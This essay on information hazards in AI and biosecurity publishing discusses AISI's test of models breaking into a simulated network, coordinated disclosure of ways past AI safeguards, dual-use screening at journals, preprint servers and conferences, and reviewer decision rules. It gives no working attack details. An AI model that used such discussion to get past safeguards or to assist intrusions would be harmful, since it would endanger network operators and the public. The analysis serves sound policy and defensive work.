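On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a test called Zero Energy, in which AI models try to break into a simulated company network. Until April, no model had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

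AISI discloses many details of its test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the network's three main parts, its protections, the models' starting point and goal, and the time, computing and money they used. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI also gives the number of runs, so readers can estimate the uncertainty in the success rate. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%.

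AISI lists many limitations. Nobody was defending the network, though its machines ran automated protection. AISI had switched off one important Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked recent security updates, and the network had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. AISI also admits that a mistake in setting up the network gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. These details are of almost no use to an attacker, but a reader who saw only the headline would overestimate what the models had done.

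AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also turned off the models' safeguards (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the results don't show whether a member of the public could get the same help. Zorz's account of the techniques mostly names the subjects involved, such as cryptography and operating system internals. Most of the possible hazard lies in the techniques themselves, so it is useful to compare the result and the description of the test with a full record of one successful run, which is much more sensitive.

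| Criterion | Result and description of the test | Full record of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Is it available anyway? | Mostly | Not if the model invented a technique |
| How actionable is it? | Barely | Very, if the technique works on ordinary networks |
| Who could use it? | Someone deciding whether AI hacking is worth trying | Trained intruders, and people with a weaker AI model |
| How does the hazard age? | It fades as the news spreads | It lasts until software makers fix the flaws and users update |

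The main finding was already partly known, because OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for hacking when it launched the model two weeks earlier. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that rating is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The test's design isn't very sensitive either, since SpecterOps, which helped AISI build the network, advertises dozens of ready-made ones in *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

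AISI's result is still more convincing than OpenAI's rating because it comes from outside the company. It will convince criminals as well as officials, which makes it an idea hazard. The price would probably encourage criminals most. For now, few people outside AI companies and governments probably have such a capable model with its safeguards off. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, that could change between about March and June 2027.

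Publishing a full record would be much worse. A weaker model that could never have invented a technique might be able to copy it, so the record could spread the ability months before open-weight models would otherwise have it. If a technique works on commercial software that people still use, AISI should report it to the maker and set a disclosure deadline separate from the date of the evaluation report. The missing updates complicate this because the makers may already have fixed some of the flaws the models used.

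By these criteria, AISI was right to publish the result. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, used the result to tell organisations to reassess their defences, and they need months to act on such advice. AISI might still keep the exact network private to stop future models from training on it. This reason is weaker now that the best models solve the network every time, but AISI could still use the network to see when open-weight models catch up.

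### Reporting flaws in AI models

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed extending coordinated disclosure from software to AI models. They argued that outsiders who find a flaw in a model often have nowhere suitable to report it, and that a company may suspend their accounts or threaten them with legal action for looking. They made three main proposals. Finders would fill in a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run programmes to receive reports and promise not to punish people who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

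The last proposal, to tell every affected company before publishing, matters most for hazard. Suppose a tester tells one company about a way past its safeguards, the company fixes it in a week, and the tester publishes. If four other companies' models have the same weakness, the tester has followed the usual procedure and still shown attackers how to get past those models' safeguards. But if the tester tells all five companies, more people could leak the method, and a small developer might not have anyone to read the report.

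A deadline much shorter than 90 days could be reasonable for a hosted model, since a fix reaches every user at once. Outsiders also can't compare the old and new versions line by line, so the fix reveals less about the flaw than a software patch does.

A fix is harder to define for a model than for ordinary software. A software flaw usually sits in a few lines of code, and once the maintainer corrects them, the same attack fails every time. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Developers can train it to fail less often or put a filter in front of it, but a slightly different request may still work, and the new training can make the model worse at refusing something else.

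Testing can't prove that a reported weakness has been completely fixed. If a tester tries it 150 times after the fix and it never works, the true success rate is probably below about 2%. At 2%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer and the finder should therefore agree in advance what rate would count as fixed, over how many attempts, and with how many variations on the original wording. If the developer can't reach that rate by the deadline, the finder could publish the failure rate but withhold the wording, so that users learn the safeguard is unreliable without learning how to defeat it.

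Developers may be unable to fix an open-weight model's weaknesses, because people can keep running the copies they have and remove any safeguards. An embargo on disclosing those weaknesses therefore needs a set end date, like the Forum's 12 months.

Developers can't repair everything that safety evaluations find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy because it is good at hacking. OpenAI can restrict who uses that ability, but it probably can't remove it without also making the model worse at finding flaws for defenders. The remaining repairs are up to everyone who runs a network. AISI couldn't reach all of them privately, so it had to tell the public.

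## Checks at journals, preprint servers and AI conferences

The AI Security Institute didn't need an editor's approval to publish its hacking results. Journals and conferences decide which papers to accept, and even preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, reject some. But several of these outlets barely consider whether describing a method could help someone cause harm.

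### Three manuscripts in 16,000

The journal editors who met in 2003 agreed to modify or refuse papers that would do more harm than good, and some publishers have since set up procedures for doing so. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, lets editors consult experts or send a manuscript to reviewers specifically to assess the risk of misuse. Springer declines the paper if that risk outweighs the benefit, and it can retract or remove a paper it has already published. But only a minority of life-science journals have a written policy on dual-use risks, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*.

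Editors rarely use these powers. *Why has not there been more research of concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects the available counts. After the American Society for Microbiology adopted the 2003 guidance, its journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review, about one in 5,300. The Nature Publishing Group saw dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. Neither count shows how many authors changed their papers.

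The counts can't confirm that very few biology papers would help anyone do serious harm, though that may well be why so few cases were reported. The microbiology editors' three cases are consistent with very different rates of hazard. If one manuscript in 5,000 is hazardous, a sample of 16,000 contains about three, and the editors could have caught them all. If one in 1,000 is hazardous, the sample contains 16, and the editors missed at least 13.

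Rappert gives several reasons to suspect that reviewers miss risks. Surveys have found that few scientists think about how someone might misuse their research. Reviewers also tend to assume the benefits of a paper but demand evidence of the risks. And they judge papers one at a time, so almost any paper looks like a small step beyond what others have published, even if the line of research as a whole is becoming dangerous.

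Some hazardous material may also never reach an editor. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said that worries about bioterrorism had led them to change some aspect of their research, such as its topic, their collaborators or how they communicated it. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to reply, so the true share could be much lower. But if it is even a few percent, authors' own caution partly explains the low rate at journals.

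A publisher could learn more by asking biosecurity experts to read a random sample of the manuscripts its editors had passed. The sample would need to be large. If the experts read 1,000 manuscripts and found no problems, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, but that could still mean up to 48 hazardous papers in 16,000. Sampling only papers about dangerous pathogens would be more efficient. The experts should also apply a current standard, since both counts are from before AI models could explain a specialist paper to a novice.

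### A day or two at the preprint servers

Preprint servers work much faster. The table covers bioRxiv (biology), medRxiv (health research) and arXiv, where many AI evaluation papers appear.

| | bioRxiv | medRxiv | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Staff, then a volunteer scientist | Staff, then a volunteer clinician or health professional | Volunteer experts in the subject |
| What they ask about harm | Whether posting the paper could harm the public | The same, with dual-use research named as an example | Nothing specific in the moderation rules |
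| Usual time | 24–48 hours | 2–4 days | Often the next working day |

Volunteers at bioRxiv (2022) pass doubtful papers back to the staff, who can consult the founders or outside advisers. The server rejects about 5% of submissions, but that figure includes papers that are on the wrong subject or aren't research articles, so it can't be compared with the journals' rates. The server gives a paper disputing the link between tobacco and cancer as an example of harmful content. An information hazard is dangerous because it is true, but a volunteer with that example in mind will look for false claims that could mislead patients.

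The volunteers at medRxiv (2022) ask the same question about public harm, but the server's rules are more explicit. Its list of material that could endanger the public includes dual-use research of concern. medRxiv accepts papers only in English because it can't screen for dangerous content in other languages.

Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, compared the policies of medRxiv, bioRxiv and arXiv. They report that medRxiv used to decline work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, then began accepting papers on the COVID-19 virus because knowledge about new variants needed to spread quickly. They found that bioRxiv had posted several papers on engineering viruses, which suggested a fairly permissive standard. They found no mention of safety, security or dual use in arXiv's account of its moderation.

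arXiv's moderation rules still mostly concern scholarly quality, relevance and format, although arXiv can decline any submission at its discretion. Its latest crackdown also concerns quality. Authors who submit unchecked AI-generated text now risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. An author who realises after posting that a paper is hazardous may also have trouble getting it removed, because arXiv considers removal requests only from people who had no legal right to license the paper.

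Practice may be stricter than the written rules, though outsiders can't tell how much screening takes place. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal on an online forum, quotes Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, as saying that dual-use screening "already happens to an extent" and that the two servers communicate regularly with arXiv.

These checks don't fit coordinated disclosure very well. Authors can't ask bioRxiv to post a paper on a set date or hold it under embargo, so a team waiting for a company to fix a weakness has to hold its manuscript until the fix is ready. This is a minor nuisance, because screening takes only a day or two.

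### Should one server's refusal bind the others?

A paper that one preprint server refuses can go to another. Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper that bioRxiv declined over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. They propose that when any server flags a paper as potentially concerning, the others agree not to post it until it has had appropriate peer review. There are far fewer major preprint servers than journals, so such an agreement is at least feasible.

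Making one preprint server's refusal binding on the others could make a large difference. Suppose an author tries five servers in turn, each with a 50% chance of recognising a hazardous paper. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the first refusal binds the others, the chance of stopping the paper is at least 50%.

The agreement would also delay harmless papers. Suppose authors submit 50,000 papers, of which 50 are hazardous, and the first server each author tries wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The agreement would then stop at least 25 hazardous papers and delay about 500 harmless ones, whose authors could otherwise have gone to another server within days. Twenty delays for each hazardous paper stopped might be acceptable if the papers concerned pandemics, but the servers would need a quick way for authors to appeal.

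Peer review is also a weak condition for lifting the restriction, since ordinary reviewers judge whether the science is sound and may not consider misuse. At least one reviewer should know something about biosecurity. The servers would also have to keep their shared list private, because a list of papers that experts find alarming is an attention hazard. The scheme would do little for papers on AI evaluations unless arXiv itself began to ask about misuse. Most of them would never go to a biology server, so arXiv would have no flag to honour.

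### What a language model found on bioRxiv

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) gives some idea of how much material a more systematic check would find. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals and for related technical and policy terms. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the title and abstract of each of the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered kinds of dual-use result, three covered pandemic potential, and five covered how much technical detail the abstract revealed. The model scored each paper three times, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

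| Step | Preprints | Share of the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 52,713 | 100% |
| Matched a keyword | 2,361 | 4.5% |
| Scored by the model | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Flagged | 232 | 0.4% |
| Estimate if the model had scored every match | About 550 | About 1% |

The 232 flagged papers are 23% of those the model scored, but the keyword search had already removed more than 95% of the full set. If the older matches resemble the recent ones, about 1% of all preprints would be flagged. The true figure could be higher, because the search would miss a paper that described a dangerous agent in unusual words.

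Even 1% is roughly 30 to 50 times the rate at which the journals flagged manuscripts. Most of that difference is probably because the two kinds of flag mean different things. An editor at the microbiology society flagged a paper by sending it for special review, while the model could flag one largely because of its subject. One criterion is whether the research involves a pathogen with pandemic potential, and the keyword search had selected papers that mention such pathogens. Sharma and colleagues say that a flag doesn't mean a paper is dangerous or its authors careless.

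The researchers also scored the keyword matches with a second model, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4.1's average score was 1.162, about six times gpt-oss's 0.19. The researchers treat this gap as part of the evidence that their method separates relevant papers from irrelevant ones, but it looks more like evidence that the two models apply the same instructions differently. Those instructions allow a model to count evidence that an abstract only implies, and one model may infer much more than another.

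The averages may also contain a mistake. The paper reports that most scores were zero and that few papers reached even 1 on any given criterion, so GPT-4.1's average over all papers and criteria should be well below 1. The reported 1.162 might cover only the flagged papers or leave out the zeros. In any case, the count of 232 comes from GPT-4.1 alone, and a server that used another model with the same threshold might get a very different number.

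The reliability figures measure how well each model agreed with itself across the three runs. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, 0.80 is good enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 didn't reach 0.80 on any criterion, and by the paper's count it reached 0.67 on eight, one of them by rounding up. Several criteria have different names in the table of these figures than in the rest of the paper, so it is hard to be sure which criterion each figure refers to.

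Scores like these can support a tentative statement about how common a subject is across hundreds of papers, but they can't justify refusing a particular paper, especially since a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly and no large group of experts checked the results. Agreement was lowest on some of the criteria about technical detail, at 0.33 for ways of obtaining a dangerous agent and 0.40 for details relevant to weapons. These criteria come closest to measuring actionability, and abstracts seldom contain such details. The method is therefore better at finding papers on a worrying subject than papers someone could act on to cause harm.

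It could still help a server decide what a person should read. The full set averages about 72 preprints a day, of which about three matched a keyword and fewer than one would have been flagged. A biosecurity expert could read three papers a day, including the methods, without help from a language model. Sharma and colleagues suggest a lighter measure, a checkbox for authors to declare dual-use content. This would take almost no effort but would miss authors who haven't noticed the problem.

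The study has an information hazard of its own. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts, scoring rules and an annotated dataset. If the annotations include each paper's scores, anyone can sort two years of biology preprints by how dangerous a model rated them. The added hazard is limited because the preprints are public and anyone could repeat the scoring with the published prompts. But other researchers could have checked most of the work from the prompts and a sample of scores, so any full list of scores should at least have had a separate review before release.

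### What AI conferences ask

Machine learning researchers publish their most important papers at conferences, so conference reviewers do much of the work that journal reviewers do in biology. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are three of the largest conferences.

NeurIPS has the most detailed rules, set out in its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference asks authors to consider whether someone could misuse their work to injure or kill people, and it refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also says that authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This is the clearest instruction about hazardous methods at any of these outlets, and it would cover many reports of how to get past an AI model's safeguards. But the owner sets the terms and may set no deadline, and the instruction doesn't help much with an open-weight model.

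The same code of ethics asks authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. The journal editors also made both commitments in 2003, and neither they nor NeurIPS set a rule for choosing between them.

At NeurIPS, if an ordinary reviewer flags a paper, it goes to volunteer ethics reviewers. In 2026, each volunteer took up to five papers and worked mainly from 6 to 20 July, according to the call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026). They advise the other reviewers and suggest changes, but can't reject papers. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. NeurIPS describes this as rare but gives no number, and says it has invited authors to revise and resubmit rejected papers. Outsiders would struggle to count the papers that changed, because authors whose papers are accepted choose whether to make their ethics reviews public.

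Many safety evaluations belong in the conference's track for evaluations and datasets, which has its own guidelines. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in this track to send a paper for ethics review only if it seems to raise an ethical issue and they don't feel able to judge the issue or suggest a remedy themselves. One of its examples, a dataset for testing child-safety safeguards that doesn't seem to have proper access controls, is close to an information hazard. The rule saves time, but it relies on reviewers knowing the limits of their knowledge. A machine learning researcher who doesn't recognize that a virology question is hazardous won't flag it.

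The track's other rules mostly push authors towards disclosure. Authors whose main contribution is a software tool must usually provide the code when they submit. Reviewers must be able to get datasets without a personal request to the authors, and access controls are for "rare cases" where ethics or the public interest requires them. A restricted virology benchmark could qualify, but authors who personally vet everyone who sees their questions could not vet anonymous reviewers themselves. An independent custodian, like the one that holds the Paraphrase Project's files, could vet the reviewers without revealing their names to the authors.

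Reviewers in this track also may not use language models. The rule protects the confidentiality of submissions, but it means reviewers can't ask a model for the information in a paper, which is one of the easiest ways to judge whether people could get that information without the paper. Authors could run that test themselves and include the results.

ICML gives reviewers less guidance on this subject. On its 2026 form, a reviewer who flags a paper chooses the expertise an ethics reviewer should have from seven categories: fairness, inappropriate applications, responsible research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance, research integrity, and "other" (ICML, 2026). None of them mentions hazardous methods. In its ethics guidelines, ICML illustrates "privacy and security" with papers that might identify individuals, so a reviewer worried about a bioweapons benchmark would probably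 have to choose "inappropriate applications" or "other".

Ethical problems can affect a paper's score at ICML. Reviewers should give one of the top two scores only to papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and ICML lists such problems among the possible reasons for giving one of the bottom two. This gives authors a stronger incentive than advice does, but ordinary reviewers apply the rule, and they may know nothing about weapons. In 2026 they had four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March, to assess each paper's ethics along with everything else about it.

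In 2024, ICLR's review form included a flag for potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications. That flag would suit a hazardous method description better than anything on ICML's list. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* included "safety and security" among eight areas of risk.

ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for conferences on language technology, report that reviewers mistakenly flag a substantial number of papers for ethics review because of a missing section or an incomplete checklist. Checking these papers leaves ethics reviewers less time for the few papers that could do real damage. Conferences could ask reviewers a narrower question, such as whether the paper contains instructions or answers that would help someone cause serious harm.

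Timing is a bigger weakness than any of these. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints while it considers their papers. In 2026, ordinary reviewers started on 29 May, ethics reviewers started on 6 July, and authors got decisions on 24 September. An author who posted a paper on arXiv in May would have made it public more than a month before an ethics reviewer saw it. The reviewer could still improve the final version or ask the authors not to release a dataset, but couldn't withdraw what people had already read.

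### Authors who post it themselves

Authors could still publish on their own websites even if every outlet had an excellent check. At the National Academies workshop on computational biology in 2025, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that many developers of AI tools for biology don't care about publications and have "completely sidestepped this entire process". AI companies' system cards don't go through these checks either. Smith and Sandbrink point out that journals also don't control news articles or conference talks, such as Ron Fouchier's on bird flu.

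Outlets' checks are still worth keeping, even though an author can post a paper elsewhere if one outlet objects. Most people who write a hazardous paper don't want to cause harm, and some don't realise there is a problem. The forum proposal that quotes Sever makes this point about people who upload dangerous material by accident. If a screener asks such an author to remove a paragraph, the author will often agree rather than post it elsewhere. Outlets shouldn't be the only safeguard, however, because some authors will refuse.

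Journals and conferences can also set conditions because authors want to publish in them. A young researcher may need a NeurIPS paper to get a job, for example. *Science* used this influence when it sent the Paraphrase Project's authors back for more detail. Preprint servers have much less influence because, as Smith and Sandbrink point out, authors have little reason to prefer one server over another and can pick one that posts papers without screening. They suggest that funders and universities require researchers to use servers with a proper review process, but funders can't impose this on a company that pays for its own research.

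If an outlet refuses a hazardous paper outright, the annoyed author may post the complete version on a personal site, perhaps with a complaint that attracts more readers. If the outlet instead asks the author to cut one table, explains why, and promises to post the rest the same day, the author has much less reason to go elsewhere. Outlets should therefore treat refusal as a last resort, even when they are confident that a paper is hazardous.

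Several people want the check to happen earlier. Gitter wants researchers to consider the harms long before they have anything to release. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that institutions and journals review high-risk manuscripts before submission, using agreed criteria for when to redact details of the methods or delay publishing them. Smith and Sandbrink favour registered reports, in which a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the work begins and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. A biosecurity expert could join that review and suggest safer methods while the researchers can still change their plans.

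Registered reports would suit an uplift trial well, since the team has to settle the tasks and scoring in advance anyway. The journal could also decide then which parts to publish, before anyone knew whether AI had helped. Registered reports would suit expert probing of a model less well, because the testers change their approach as they go and can't describe in advance what they will find.

When a company publishes an evaluation on its own site, the company or an outside body that sees the full version has to decide what to disclose. A journal or preprint server can still influence that decision indirectly. If arXiv or NeurIPS published a clear standard for describing hazardous methods, with examples of what to cut and what to leave in, a company could apply it to a system card that neither would review.

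## How the judgements compare

Evaluators, editors and biosecurity boards have used all four criteria for marginal hazard, but seldom all in the same case. The table compares nine of their decisions, one of which predates the journal editors' 2003 statement. In that case, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse numbers published a paper in 2001 on a modified mousepox virus that had killed vaccinated mice. People worried that a similar change could help smallpox, a related virus, overcome its vaccine. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government judged publishing safer than withholding the paper, largely because another group might otherwise accidentally make a far more dangerous virus.

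The entries under the four criteria are judgements people made at the time. A dash means a criterion played no clear part in the public argument.

| Case | Who decided | Available anyway? | Actionable? | Who could use it? | How would it age? | Withheld | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Authors and the Australian government | Others might find it by accident | Critics: yes, if applied to smallpox | Careless scientists as well as attackers | — | Nothing | Researchers worked on drugs against smallpox |
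| Milk supply, 2005 | The academy behind *PNAS*, against official advice | Yes, on the web | Academy: no. Officials: a "road map" | Terrorists | — | Nothing, after a month's delay | No recorded attempt |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | *Science* and *Nature*, advised by the NSABB | Fouchier's mutations existed in nature, but separately | Board: yes, then "not immediately" | A person, organisation or government | — | Nothing, after six or seven months | No public evidence of misuse |
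| Botulinum toxin H, 2013 | Authors and journal | No | Yes, it might make the toxin easier to obtain | — | Safer once an antitoxin exists | Genetic sequence | Existing antitoxins turned out to work |
| WMDP questions, 2024 | Authors, with expert raters | — | Not directly, since they covered precursors | — | — | 122 biology questions | No reports of misuse |
| Paraphrase Project, 2023–25 | Authors, then *Science* | Design tools yes, record of misses no | Somewhat, the code most of all | — | Release once the risk falls, no date | Sequences, record of misses, code | Two of four patched tools did well in a harder test |
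| Novices at a computer, 2026 | Authors | — | No, nothing instructional | People without training | — | Private questions and answers | Too soon to tell |
| BioDisclose, 2026 | Authors | — | Graded on four levels | People with some scientific background | — | Full prompts, most serious responses | Too soon to tell |
| Software flaws found by Claude, 2026 | Anthropic | — | Yes, until fixed | — | Until a fix or a deadline | Write-ups, at first | Known fixes for 12% by November |

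Actionability came up every time. Ageing came up in only three cases, and only Anthropic attached a deadline.

The AI evaluators always held something back, while three of the four older biology cases ended in full publication. This is partly because an evaluator can remove an answer key and still report the score, whereas the dangerous bird flu mutations were themselves the finding. The choice of cases also matters, since the biology papers people remember are the ones that caused controversy.

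The last column is a poor guide to who was right. Only the botulinum decision has come close to being settled, and that was possible because it rested on a claim another laboratory could test. Nobody can test a decision to publish in the same way.

### What each group knows and fears

Evaluators wrote the test, so they know what is in it and which parts a reader could do without. They usually know less about what an attacker lacks. AI companies have less need than academics to publish.

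Editors know what other scientists need to repeat an experiment. But Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, argue that scientists and publishers are badly placed to judge how dangerous publication would be, because this often depends on security matters outside their field or on classified information. Careers and profits also give them reasons to publish. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, said he would have published the 1918 flu paper even if the NSABB had voted against it. The board had voted unanimously in favour, so he did not have to go against its advice.

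Government officials are under the opposite pressure. People will blame a regulator who lets through a paper that is later used in an attack, but the regulator will get no credit if the paper leads to a vaccine ten years later. Evans and colleagues therefore expect regulators to overestimate harms and underestimate benefits. The health department's objection to the milk paper fits this well, since its spokesman complained that the department would have to deal with the consequences.

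The NSABB fits less well. It only gives advice, and it eventually supported publication of both the 1918 and the bird flu papers. Its members also had a reason not to be too strict, because NIH coordinated the board and could shape its membership while paying for some of the research the board might criticise. In 2014, as concern about gain-of-function experiments grew, NIH dismissed the board's remaining original members.

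These differences help explain which criterion each group relied on. The academy defended the milk paper mainly on availability, which an editor can check with a search engine. The NSABB started from what a hostile reader could make, because its members had been appointed to consider that. AI evaluators have mostly looked for parts they could detach. None of these approaches is unreasonable, but the judgement on a paper could depend on which group reviewed it first.

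### How far do experts agree?

People with the same job disagree too. At the 2025 National Academies workshop on computational biology, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience described the review of the Paraphrase Project's first report. He said reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. This may be partly why the version *Science* first saw was too vague to reproduce.

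EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that makes AI models of proteins, asked outside experts whether its ESM-3 model made harm more likely or lowered the barriers to it, and whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks. It told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and leave out imagined ones. The experts agreed fairly easily, and EvolutionaryScale's Nick Sofroniew thought the instruction might be the reason.

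The instruction is sensible, but the experts' agreement has other possible explanations. The company had excluded millions of viral sequences from the training data, so the experts may have had less to argue about. The exclusion also made the model somewhat less useful for studying viruses. Reviewers can also agree because nobody has asked them about harder cases, such as a risk that will become serious when laboratory tools improve. Such a risk is neither concrete nor immediate, but it may still be the main reason to withhold something permanent.

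The best study of the subject is *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025). The researchers gave 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students four real projects from iGEM, a competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers rated each project, working alone with questions adapted from US government guidance.

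For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings spanned four of the five possible scores. Their ratings varied at least as much as the students' did. The experts' estimates of how much synthetic biology research could qualify as dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%, although they had the official definition in front of them.

The experts also disagreed about what to do. The form listed eight possible precautions, from extra training to stopping the project, and two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60% of them, which is little better than chance. The average expert endorsed 2.43 of the eight, or about 30%, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time.

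The precaution closest to a publication decision was a plan for communicating the results, which could include redacting them. Experts and students together endorsed it in 58 of 100 assessments.

Greene and colleagues think their study may overstate the problem, because they chose projects that were neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous, and their reviewers couldn't discuss projects with one another or question the teams. However, borderline projects are the ones that get sent to reviewers.

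Expert agreement is also low outside biosecurity. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) measured how much experts agreed when rating published papers. For new findings, by far the largest category, agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) studied experts who rated the safety of chatbot answers. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores came from real differences between the answers, and they disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. They also disagreed systematically because they held different views about what an AI should do for a patient, and clearer instructions won't remove that kind of disagreement.

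People agree much more when the question is narrower. Zhu and colleagues report agreement of 0.93 between two annotators who used the BioDisclose scale to grade how much usable detail 250 AI responses contained. The annotators had written definitions and a list of the critical details for each scenario, and they did not have to judge how dangerous a response was or whether anyone should publish it. Definitions alone may not be enough, since the language model that Sharma and colleagues used to screen abstracts often gave inconsistent answers. It seems likely that reviewers can agree about what a text contains, and that most disagreement starts when they have to judge who would misuse it and how much risk is acceptable.

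### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement matters more under some decision rules than others. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of well-meaning people who each make an honest but imperfect estimate of whether an action would do good. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken, even if the average estimate is sensible. The larger the group, the higher the most optimistic estimate is likely to be.

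Suppose ten laboratories independently discover the same hazardous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.35 = 65%

With five laboratories it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. Nobody has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and printed it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than the information would.

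The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block something. If ten reviewers look at a safe paper, each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, and a single objection is enough to block it, the authors will withhold it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could return from the underworld only if everything wept for him, but one giantess refused. The review Diggans described worked in much the same way, since the authors tried to satisfy everybody.

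Both versions can occur at once. For example, a careful team might cut its harmless paper after sending it to ten reviewers, while the least careful of ten teams that know a hazardous method discloses it.

The 65% figure holds only if reviewers make their mistakes independently. Reviewers who have read the same papers will often be wrong together, which brings the figure down towards 10%. Leaning towards caution also makes sense because publication is irreversible. But people should choose how cautious to be, and a one-objection rule makes that depend on how many reviewers happen to be on the email.

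Someone who knows about the curse can partly correct for it on their own. A scientist who could publish a finding, and who notices that several others could have done so and didn't, should treat their silence as evidence against publishing. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but someone who is one of four people able to act should do so only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. It is hard to find out who the others are and what they think, because asking them may mean telling them the secret.

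Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to this. Much of what we now call progress came from people who ignored their peers, and they find it embarrassing that, under their principle, Galileo seemingly should have kept quiet. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, but the public, which had the most to gain from it, had no vote.

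An employee who knows that an AI company has hidden an alarming test result is in a position like Ellsberg's, and a vote among colleagues would be the wrong way to decide whether to disclose it. The unilateralist's curse is a much better argument for caution about releasing an answer key or a working attack than for keeping quiet about a model having failed a test.

### Votes and vetoes

A majority vote would stop a single reviewer from blocking a paper. Bostrom and colleagues find that it does well in their model, in which people are as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic. Reviewers of hazardous research may be too optimistic more often, because a danger can be hard to see. If each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of objecting to a safe paper and only a 30% chance of spotting the problem in a hazardous one, a majority vote will usually let the hazardous paper through.

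| Objections needed to withhold | Safe papers withheld | Hazardous papers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 97% |
| Two | 26% | 85% |
| Three | 7% | 62% |
| Six (a majority) | 0.01% | 5% |

With these numbers, a majority vote would let nearly everything through. Requiring two or three objections looks much better, though the right number depends on how bad the hazard could be. The first row might be acceptable for a possible pandemic.

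Greene and colleagues' results show how much the voting rule can matter. Two of the eight experts who assessed one project, on using insects to deliver protective viruses to crops, would have stopped it. Suppose a quarter of all experts agree with them. A random five-person panel, the minimum size under the 2024 US policy, would then stop the project 76% of the time if one objection is enough, but about 10% of the time under majority voting.

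Votes also discard information. If nine members of a panel are machine learning researchers and the tenth is a virologist who has seen the technique work, the vote count is nearly useless.

### Written reasons

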